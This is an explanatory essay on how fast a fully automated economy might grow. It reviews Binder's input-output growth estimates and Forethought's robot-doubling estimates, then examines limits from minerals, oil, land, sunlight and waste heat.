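Results for other rich countries are similar to those for the United States. Calculated with coarser data and assuming free labour, their rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. This range excludes Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose figures Binder considered unreliable.

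Replacing workers costs little in the central estimate. A $30,000 robot body works day and night and does the physical work of about four people. A server with eight AI chips, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre, does the mental work of about 130 people. Robot manufacturing and data centres together make up only about 2% of output in the mix of industries that grows fastest. Construction makes up about 20%, up from 5% today, and machinery 17%, up from 1%.

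If robots and chips both cost ten times as much, the series' figures imply that the round-the-clock growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46 and the doubling time rises from 0.9 to 1.5 years. These figures don't support Binder's later claim that even a tenfold increase in those costs would not significantly affect the growth rate. A tenfold error is quite possible, because the compute estimate rests on a guess about the human brain's processing power, and plausible values span four orders of magnitude.

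Delays matter much more here than in an ordinary economy. If a building takes L years to become useful, the materials in it could have multiplied by e^(gL) at a growth rate of g per year. With a growth rate of 0.8 and a delay of two years, they could have multiplied about fivefold. In the machinery and electricity example, a one-year delay on all machinery lowers the growth rate from 0.40 to 0.28. Binder assumes average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Since builders commit materials gradually, six months corresponds to about a year of construction. With an average delay of two years for buildings and none for equipment, the growth rate with round-the-clock operation would be 0.49 instead of 0.79, before accounting for the extra mining and energy requirements.

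The last row of the table uses a standard model of saving, in which

growth rate = (λ − ρ)/η.

Here λ is the maximum growth rate, ρ measures how much less people care about the future than the present, and η measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as they get richer. Published estimates of η mostly lie between 1 and 2. If η is 2 and ρ is close to zero, people reinvest half of output and the economy grows at half its maximum rate.

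These are growth rates of physical output, not of GDP. Binder doesn't try to convert them into GDP growth, because goods that machines make without human help would become very cheap compared with whatever still needed people. An economy could double its output of steel, machinery and electricity every year while GDP grew much more slowly, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the 30% annual growth that Erdil and Besiroglu considered.

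### Starting from today's economy

Today's economy cannot grow at the maximum rate, because it has too many restaurants, shops and houses and too few machine-tool factories. The two-industry example shows how this delays growth. Suppose the economy starts with 200 units of machinery, 40 in machinery factories and 160 in power stations. The power stations generate 32 units of electricity a year, 8 for the factories and 24 for households. The factories make 40 units of machinery a year, but 20 of them only replace worn-out equipment, so the stock of machinery initially grows by 10% a year.

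Now suppose households keep using 24 units of electricity, and investors divide all additional machinery equally between factories and the power stations that supply them. Machinery output doubles after 2.4 years, but electricity output takes 5 years, because most of the existing power stations serve households and contribute nothing to growth. The next doubling of electricity output takes only 2.5 years.

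Binder's model of the transition works in the same way with 71 industries. A planner chooses how much each industry produces and invests, and tries to reach the fastest-growing mix as soon as possible. Consumption of each industry's output can't fall below its present level. Since every industry needs energy, Binder treats the output of utilities, mainly electricity, as the best single measure of the economy's size. The table shows how many years that output takes to reach each multiple of today's level, not counting construction delays.

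| Scenario | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, equipment runs as much as today | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Robots and compute at estimated cost, equipment runs as much as today | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Robots and compute at estimated cost, equipment runs round the clock | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

Machinery and metals double within months. Rapid growth requires far more of them than the economy now produces, so they receive investment first. Utilities grow more slowly because they already serve the whole economy, which leaves less spare output to redirect, and because power stations require so much capital. Construction delays of about half a year lengthen the fastest case from 2.4 years to about 4.

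With round-the-clock operation and no delays, utilities double in 3.8 years if people save 30% of output and in 2.6 years if they save 50%. Saving more than about 70% doesn't speed up growth further, because the limit is then the capacity of the industries that make capital goods such as turbines, and cutting back on consumption such as restaurant meals doesn't add to that capacity.

Tearing down existing capital for parts doesn't help much either. American fixed assets are worth about $50 trillion, but most of the capital that a fast-growing economy wouldn't need is in housing, shops, offices and hospitals. People still use much of it, and a house contains little that is useful in a factory. Even if builders could recover an unrealistically large share of the materials, the planner would save at most a few months.

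The present make-up of the economy is thus a hard bottleneck for a year or two and a soft one after that. Spending in the first year can't buy machine tools that nobody has the capacity to make. Much of the extra spending would meanwhile raise prices, as it did when Nvidia's customers competed for scarce chips. Binder expects investors to outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods would at first become more expensive. Factories might even hire more people during the boom.

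### Better methods for an automated economy

Today's factories suit expensive workers and low interest rates. Binder therefore also relaxed the assumption of fixed proportions and estimated how fast the economy could grow if firms changed their methods without inventing anything new. With equipment running round the clock and the shortest building times that seem achievable, the estimated starting growth rate is 0.68 a year.

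The best-supported change is to stop paying for things needed only for human workers, such as offices, payroll departments and driver's cabs. This raises the rate to 0.88. Three other changes are less certain. AI managers could bring average plants closer to the best ones. Firms could use more robot labour and less of other kinds of capital, because the robots and compute that replace a worker cost only about 8% of the worker's wage. They could also build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, because the economy would grow so fast that a machine designed to last thirty years would be a negligible part of it for nearly all that time. Together, the four changes raise the rate to between 1.28 and 1.41.

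Older production methods could raise the maximum growth rate further. Calculated with free labour, the American economy's maximum growth rate has more than halved since 1947 because companies replaced workers with more machinery. A 1947 steel mill needed more people than a modern one but less capital per ton of steel, which would be an advantage if robots did the work. Binder found 97 industries whose products were comparable across decades and let the model pick the cheapest method from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. Combining these methods with better management, more disposable equipment and no facilities for people gives a rate of 1.69 to 1.84.

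Binder's central range is 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. This range is considerably less reliable than the original estimate. For instance, the upper figures in the previous two paragraphs depend on the AI model Claude's guesses about how much cheaper each type of equipment could become, which are not based on any measurements.

Delays also limit what better methods can achieve. In an economy with one kind of capital, the growth rate g satisfies

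g·e^(gL) = a,

where a is the yearly output from a unit of capital and L is the delay before new capital comes into use. With a delay of half a year, doubling a from 1 to 2 raises the growth rate from 0.70 to 1.13, an increase of about 60%. With no delay, growth would double. The faster the economy already grows, the less it gains from using capital more efficiently and the more it gains from building faster.

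### Estimates from the cost of a robot

A year earlier, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar had reached a similar figure with a simpler method in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They asked how long the world's robots and other automated machinery would take to double in number if AI could control them as well as people control their bodies. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

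Davidson and Hadshar base their first estimate on American manufacturers, which added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. That ratio suggests a doubling time of about two years. They think superhuman management could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, and conclude that it would be roughly a year or less. The calculation leaves out the power stations and mines that manufacturers depend on. Electricity generation needs far more capital per dollar of output than manufacturing does, so Binder's tables, which cover the whole supply chain, are the better guide.

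The second estimate starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. Working day and night at the pace of a very productive person, it would do about $240,000 of work a year and pay for itself in five months. But the price of a robot today includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. If the number of robots doubled every year, manufacturers would have to pay for new factories in one year instead of spreading the cost over ten. To account for this and the expense of building quickly, Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the doubling time to between one and two years. They then shorten it to about a year or less because AI would also replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price.

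The agreement between these estimates and Binder's is weaker confirmation than it appears, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting the first method, and they put less weight on the second.

Forethought differs from Binder mainly in what comes before and after this stage. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to direct human workers before robots can replace them. Better workers, better-run firms and a shift of office staff into manual jobs could raise physical output about tenfold. Once robots have replaced human workers, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double faster and faster as manufacturers gain experience. Judging by other industries, the cost of making robots would halve after every one to five doublings, and each halving would double the growth rate. If each halving took three doublings, the first three doublings would take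 three years, the next three 18 months, and the three after that nine months. Davidson and Hadshar suggest a limit of days or weeks per doubling, based on how fast animals such as fruit flies and rats multiply.

### If some work still needs people

Binder's growth rates apply only if machines can do all the work in the industries that supply one another. Machines would have to install wiring, repair mining equipment and keep a chip factory running, but they wouldn't have to replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters, whose services a steel mill doesn't need. Binder accepts that economists who predict slow growth may turn out to be right about automation, in which case the disagreement would be about technology rather than how an automated economy works.

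Binder also argues that a small gap in automation would matter little. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This 20-fold limit is Erdil and Besiroglu's ceiling with σ at zero, and it assumes displaced workers can do the remaining task. At one doubling a year, the economy would reach it in a little over four years. Binder expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by then, but that is a forecast about technology, which the input-output tables can't support.

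### A planner in place of investors

The transition model assumes a planner who knows from the first day how many machine tools and power stations the economy will need years later. Real companies have to guess future demand. TSMC, for example, expanded its chip-packaging capacity only after demand had exceeded it, and American power companies have been slow to build despite much higher payments.

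Binder uses the planner as a modelling device and relies on competition to produce similar investment in practice. If two countries start at the same size with a maximum growth rate of 0.8, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first will produce more than twice as much after two years. In a July 2026 interview with Fin Moorhouse on Forethought's podcast, Binder argued that this makes choosing slower growth unstable under competition. Regulation could slow the process, but Binder expects the factories to move to whichever state or country allows them.

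The whole economy would not have to take part. In a simpler calculation, investors put a fixed share of today's GDP each year into a separate automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if that share is 13%, roughly what the United States now invests in physical capital, and in about twelve years if it is only 0.1%. This is Binder's best answer to the objection, because compounding makes up for a small start. However, the calculation assumes that the automated sector can buy whatever it needs from the rest of the economy, including goods that few factories make.

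Competition gives companies a reason to invest, but it doesn't coordinate them or shorten their waits. The estimates of the shortest achievable building times assume that permits take no time. They also exclude the multi-year backlogs for turbines and transformers, because a large transformer takes only three months to make and the rest of the wait is a queue. That is reasonable if transformer makers have been expanding in step with everyone else, but in the first years companies would still be waiting in the queue.

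A reader who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse 2026) on an online forum commented that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is. The comment is fair, because a maximum growth rate is evidence against the claim that physical production could never expand so fast, but it doesn't predict what investors, voters and regulators will do.

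### Chips inside the averages

Even 398 industries are too few to separate every essential input. The government reports capital stocks for only about 70 broad industries, so each of the 398 gets the capital intensity of its broad group. In the model, a chip plant therefore needs no more capital per dollar of output than the rest of electronics manufacturing. The model also treats the United States as a closed economy, as if American factories could use average American equipment to make the advanced chips that now come from Taiwan.

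Binder found that more detailed tables give slightly higher growth rates. For the United States with free labour, the rate is 0.57 with 71 industries and 0.61 with 398. The extra detail only lets the model give more weight to industries that need less capital, and adds no information about how fast a particular industry can expand.

A commenter on the series suggested that producing the most advanced chips might be the main obstacle to annual doubling. Binder replied that chips make up too small a share of the economy's capital for this to be likely, even under pessimistic cost assumptions, and that a larger chip industry could make up for long lead times. Binder had not examined the question in detail, however, and acknowledged that a chip bottleneck could be hidden within a larger sector. The commenter responded that the answer depended on whether massive spending could speed up such a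 complex industry, and that the shortage might not appear until the fourth doubling. Another reader said that older types of chips might be much easier to scale up than the most advanced ones.

As with German gas, an input with a small share can still limit growth if spending more on it doesn't increase its supply. If chip output could double only every three years and inputs were used in fixed proportions, the number of automated workers and everything they make would eventually double only every three years too. Better software could loosen this limit, but Binder's main calculation holds technology fixed.

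The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows how much an industry average can differ from what happens at a single factory. It calculates a payback time for each industry, which is how long the industry's capital takes to produce enough to replace itself, counting all the inputs it uses indirectly. The payback time for computing is 0.028 years, or about ten days, the shortest of the seven industries that Binder lists. But TSMC needs two to three years to build a new chip factory. The payback time measures how much of the economy's output the equipment uses up and leaves out how long people or robots need to build it and make it work.

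Energy is the tightest constraint by this measure, because oil and gas extraction and power generation have the longest payback times of any industry. If energy were free, the maximum growth rate in this version of the model would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and silicon chips could plausibly constrain growth more than energy does, since their supply chains are longer and harder to analyse from physical principles.

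## Minerals, fuels, land and sunlight in the long run

Factories can build more factories, but they can't make copper ore, land or sunlight. How much these limits matter depends on what happens when each resource runs short. Miners can keep extracting most metals if they accept rising costs. Solar or nuclear power can replace oil and gas, though the economy would then grow more slowly. The Earth's land area and the sunlight that reaches the planet are fixed.

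### Mining poorer ores

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder tested how rising extraction costs would affect the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which a fully automated economy could expand. That rate is 0.79 a year with equipment running round the clock and robots and compute at their estimated cost. The table shows how it falls if extraction needs 2, 5, 10 or 20 times as much capital per unit of output.

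| Resource that becomes costlier | 2 times | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Coal | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Other minerals, such as stone and sand | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| All of these together | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.17 |

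If all extraction took twice the capital, the economy's doubling time would rise from about eleven months to a year. At 20 times the capital, it would be just over four years. Most of the slowdown comes from oil and gas, which use far more capital than the rest of mining. If only copper, nickel, lead and zinc took 20 times the capital, the growth rate would fall by only about 5%.

Copper is probably the metal that matters most. Its ore grade, the percentage of metal in the rock, has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today. A mine must dig up and crush 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper at a grade of 0.5%, and 400 tonnes at 0.25%. Binder therefore assumes that the capital needed per tonne of copper is inversely proportional to the grade. This probably overstates the rise in total costs, because mills turn any ore into a concentrate of about 30% copper, so the cost of smelting doesn't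 depend on the ore's original grade. One study of 34 metals found that halving the grade raises the energy used along the whole supply chain by only about half. However, the cost of mining and milling alone can more than double when the grade halves, because poorer ores need finer grinding.

Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so recycling can't supply a much larger economy. Doubling the stock of buildings and machines means mining about another 800 million tonnes. The extraction totals below for the two larger economies are based on the same proportion.

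| Size of the economy | Copper mined in total, million tonnes | Grade of the poorest ore in use | Capital per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 800 | 0.5% | 1.0 |
| 2 times | 1,600 | 0.37% | 1.4 |
| 5 times | 4,000 | 0.25% | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 8,000 | 0.15% | 3.3 |

The last row is doubtful. Estimates of all the copper in ore deposits, including undiscovered ones, come to 5,000 to 6,000 million tonnes, less than the extra 7,200 million that an economy ten times as large would need. Conventional milling also becomes impractical at a grade of about 0.2%.

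Copper mining meets what geologists call the mineralogical barrier when the concentration of copper in rock falls below about 0.1%. In richer ores, copper forms separate mineral grains, which mills can crush free and float off. In ordinary rock, single copper atoms are locked inside the crystals of other minerals, so extracting them requires breaking down the rock chemically, which takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. The cost of copper therefore rises gradually only until mining reaches this barrier.

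Copper is a soft bottleneck, mainly because industry can replace much of it with aluminium, which makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium. An aluminium wire needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but weighs half as much. Motors and transformers wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times as large. Smelting a tonne of aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity, so replacing a tonne of copper wire takes about 7.5. At that rate, replacing all 23 million tonnes of copper that the world mines each year would take about 170 terawatt-hours, well under half of what Kim and colleagues expected American AI data centres to use in 2030.

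Some rarer metals are harder to replace. Dysprosium keeps strong magnets working at high temperatures, but it occurs in fixed ratios with other rare earths, so getting enough of it could mean mining 50 to 100 times its weight in unwanted metals. Magnets without rare earths store about a tenth as much energy. A reader of the series calculated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the whole economy produces, although demand would shrink as prices rose. Binder's growth rates can't be used to judge how serious such shortages would be, because they include the extra cost of mining but assume that miners can always deliver the quantity industry wants.

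Past prices are a weak guide to how well technology can make up for poorer ores. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that copper, tin and three other metals would be cheaper in ten years. After adjusting for inflation, all five were. But *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) reports that Simon would have lost on four of them if the bet had run until 2011.

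### Replacing oil and gas

Oil is the resource most likely to run out. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion remain recoverable. Binder estimates that about a third of the oil used so far, roughly 500 billion barrels, went into making the capital that exists today. Building a second capital stock of the same size would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including the fuel that vehicles and heating would burn in the meantime. Expanding the stock fivefold would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion, far more than is left.

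Natural gas could support an economy about eight to ten times as large as today's, and coal an even larger one. A reader objected that companies already make liquid fuel from coal and gas, and Binder agreed that the oil limit applies only to current production methods. But burning that much coal would be catastrophic for the climate, so the economy would probably have to switch to electricity.

Binder estimated how that switch would affect growth by removing fossil fuels from the model and building the whole electricity supply from one technology at a time. One unit of electricity replaces three units of fuel, because electric motors waste less energy than engines. The table gives the maximum growth rate per year at actual or projected equipment costs. The fossil-fuel economy grows at 0.79 a year, or 0.58 once oil and gas take five times as much capital to extract.

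| Power source | 2023 costs | 2030 costs | 2035 costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Nuclear | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Wind | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Solar without storage | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

At 2030 costs, solar power with batteries gives a doubling time of about a year and a half, and nuclear power about 1.4 years. In a later summary, Binder puts the doubling time of an electrified economy closer to two years than one.

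Compared with a fossil-fuel economy after depletion, switching to solar with batteries lowers the growth rate from 0.58 to 0.45. This is a fairer comparison than the drop from 0.79, because cheap oil would not last beyond the first few doublings. But four hours of batteries can't power a grid through the night, as a reader pointed out and Binder accepted, so the solar estimate is too optimistic about storage. It is also too pessimistic in leaving out the other energy sources a real grid would use.

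Panels designed for rapid growth rather than a 25-year life might remove most of the penalty. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder designs a thin plastic solar film that lasts one year, along with its cables, converters and batteries. The whole system would take about ten days to generate the energy needed to make it, compared with about a year for today's panels. Counting the factories and the delays in building them, energy supply could double in about 16 days. This estimate of what physics and engineering might allow depends on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale, and on factory designs that Binder worked out with the AI model Claude.

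Even this system needs minerals. Covering all the world's land with it would generate about 6,000 terawatts (TW) and require 5,269 million tonnes of copper. Binder's analysis lists known copper resources of 1,500 million tonnes, enough for a little over a quarter of the land. Its claim that copper would become a constraint only after panels covered most of the land therefore holds only if miners find much more copper or engineers use less. The known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out much earlier, at around 100 TW, about five times the world's present energy use. Iodine is also available from seawater, and designs without caesium should be possible.

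### Growth on a fixed amount of land

Land differs from the oil in the 1974 resource models because using it this year leaves just as much for next year. It therefore doesn't force output to shrink, but it can still slow growth. Trammell and Korinek's rule for long-run growth with a fixed factor comes from a Cobb-Douglas function, which for a fully automated economy can be written

Y = A·K^(1−β)·Z^β,

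where K is capital, including the robots and AI systems that do the work, Z is the fixed amount of land and β is land's share of income. Since Z doesn't change, output grows at the rate

g = gA + (1 − β)·gK,

where gA is productivity growth and gK is the growth rate of capital. If people save a constant fraction of output, capital eventually grows as fast as output does. Putting g in place of gK and rearranging gives

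g = gA/β.

If land's share of income, β, is 10%, productivity growth of 1% a year supports output growth of 10% a year. Before full automation, labour is in effect a fixed factor too. If labour and land together earn two-thirds of income, the same productivity growth supports output growth of only 1.5% a year. Full automation makes labour reproducible, so only land, with its small share of income, still limits growth.

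Growth can take many decades to reach the long-run rate given by the formula. Suppose β is 10%, the capital stock starts at three times yearly output, people save 30% of income and 5% of capital wears out each year. Output then grows by 5.5% in the first year and by about 7.4% after fifty years, still well short of the long-run rate of 10%. β could also change in the meantime. Britain escaped the limits of its farmland largely because new technology made production depend less on land.

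If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between land and everything else is below 1, output has a ceiling. With σ at 0.5 and land's share of income starting at 10%, the ceiling is 10 times the initial level of output. Only technology that makes the land itself more productive can raise the ceiling.

Trammell and Korinek think such a limit is unlikely to bind in the foreseeable future. Natural resources earn less than 5% of income, and that share is not clearly rising. But the share has stayed low while extraction of oil, gas and ore grew, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if quantities stopped growing. An economy growing by 30% a year would also reach such a limit sooner. If the fixed factor started with 5% of income and σ were 0.5, its share would reach half once output had risen tenfold, which would take about nine years at that rate.

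Nine years of such growth would still be extraordinary. Erdil and Besiroglu asked only whether growth could reach 30% a year, and a limit at 10 or 100 times present output leaves room for a temporary acceleration. For a forecast of the next few decades, how quickly companies can get building permits and power connections may therefore matter more than how much land or energy exists.

Wages would not keep up with total output. If robots can replace workers perfectly, a worker earns what a robot earns for the same work. In the long run, investors keep building robots until another one earns only an ordinary return, so wages level off while output continues to grow. If technical progress improves the robots, wages fall. For example, if each robot does 3% more work every year but earns its owner the same return, the price of a given amount of work falls by about 3% a year, and so does the wage.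 Without a fixed factor, better robots would leave wages unchanged.

Wages can still rise if robots are imperfect substitutes for people. When all progress goes into machines, Trammell and Korinek's condition for rising wages is that σ, the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers, is below 1/β, where β is land's share of income. If land earns 5% of income, σ must be below 20, which is probably true for most kinds of work. If land earns 25%, σ must be below 4. A larger land share therefore makes workers more likely to lose from automation.

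### Cheap goods and the price of scarce ones

*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) shows that land rents could fall as well as rise once machines make everything else cheap, depending on whether people end up spending more or less on the automated goods.

In a simple example, an economy has a fixed amount of land and 100 units of a general resource, such as raw materials. People can use the resource directly or turn it into automated goods. They divide whatever they don't spend on automated goods equally between renting land and using the resource directly. At first an automated good costs 1 unit and people buy 60 of them. This leaves 40 units of the resource for direct use, so total land rent is also 40. Landowners receive this rent as income and spend it, so total spending equals total income. Then better technology halves the price of automated goods. The table shows three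 possible responses.

| | Automated goods bought | Spending on them | Land rent | Land rent measured in automated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price falls | 60 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| People buy a little more | 80 | 40 | 60 | 120 |
| People buy twice as much | 120 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| People buy much more | 150 | 75 | 25 | 50 |

Rent rises only if total spending on automated goods falls, which leaves people more to bid for land. If people buy so much more when these goods get cheaper that their total spending on them rises, less remains for land and rent falls. Rent rises if people tire of automated goods quickly enough that having 1% more of them lowers the value of another unit by more than 1%. Even where rent falls, land becomes more expensive relative to automated goods, as the last column shows.

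Demand for AI has so far grown fast enough to suggest that the last row applies. According to Litowitz and colleagues, the price of a given level of AI capability has fallen about tenfold a year. AI systems processed very roughly a trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day in mid-2024, and 10 to 100 times as many a year later. If the average price per token also fell tenfold, total spending stayed level or rose. The average price probably fell by less, because many users moved to better and more expensive models, so spending probably rose by more than this.

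Song's condition implies that such strong demand should hold down the price of scarce things elsewhere in the economy. But in the model, making automated goods requires no land or other fixed input. Real data centres need grid connections and power, and the price of generating capacity in the PJM region rose more than tenfold as companies planned more data centres. The condition is therefore a less reliable guide to the price of things AI companies need, such as power, than to the price of a house by the sea.

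Something in fixed supply can still be cheap. Song, for example, considers the owners of a fixed stock of chips. If people want only a certain amount of AI output and better software lets the chips produce it easily, the chips' scarcity rent falls toward zero, even though the number of chips hasn't changed. If demand continues to exceed what the chips can produce, the rent persists.

### Sunlight and waste heat

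Energy use can't grow forever on one planet. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculated how soon it would reach several physical limits. If demand grows at a constant rate r, the time until a limit is

t = k/r,

where k measures how far away the limit is. For a limit on yearly energy use, k is the natural logarithm of the limit divided by present use.

The world now uses about 633 exajoules of energy a year, and about 5.5 million exajoules of sunlight reach the Earth each year. The ratio is about 8,650, and its natural logarithm, k, is 9.1. Energy use would have to double about 13 times to equal the sunlight reaching the Earth. That would take about 300 years at 3% annual growth, with demand doubling every 23 years, or about 60 years at 15%, with demand doubling every 4.6 years.

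| Limit | Doublings | Years at 3% growth | Years at 15% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 13 | 302 | 60 |
| Waste heat boils the oceans | 14 | 333 | 67 |
| Fusion uses up the oceans' deuterium | 29 to 32 | 680 | 147 |
| Total output of the Sun | 44 | 1,020 | 204 |

Deuterium, a form of hydrogen, is a possible fuel for fusion power. The deuterium in the oceans contains more than 20 million times as much energy as all remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium, but at 15% growth it would run out less than 90 years after the sunlight limit was reached.

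The first two limits are generous. Using all the sunlight would require perfectly efficient panels over every ocean and forest. Binder's solar film, spread over all the world's land, would produce about 300 times present energy use, which is only about eight doublings. Waste heat from fusion or fission would also do serious harm long before the oceans boiled. By the same physics, and ignoring climate feedback, heat equal to about 4% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs would warm the planet by about 3°C. Energy use would also reach that level after eight doublings. An economy that doubled its energy use every year would reach either of these lower limits within a decade.

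The 15% rate is much less certain than the physics. It is the recent growth rate of AI's electricity use, which was only 1.5% of the world's total in 2024, but the formula applies it to all energy use from the start. Nachtrieb and Smith also ran a simulation in which AI's energy use grows by 15% a year and all other energy use by 2%. In that simulation, solar panels cover the Earth's surface around 2100, and deuterium runs out around 2200.

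These dates apply to economic growth only if energy use rises in proportion to output. If output grew by 15% a year while energy efficiency improved by 2.5% a year, about the American rate after 1973, energy use would grow by roughly 12.5% a year and reach the sunlight limit in 73 years instead of 60. Energy prices would also rise as supplies ran short, which would encourage people to save energy and make some uses of AI unprofitable. Nachtrieb and Smith mention both effects, but neither slows demand in their formula.

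The potential gains from efficiency depend on what the economy produces. *The AI Industrial Explosion* reports that the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy that chemistry allows, so perfecting them would let output double only about once without using more energy. Computing has far more room to improve. Litowitz and colleagues estimate that producing a token takes about 5 × 10^19 times the theoretical minimum energy. That minimum covers only the information in the finished token, not the roughly one trillion calculations used to produce it, so no known method could come close to it. Even so, computing could keep growing long after metal production had reached its limits.
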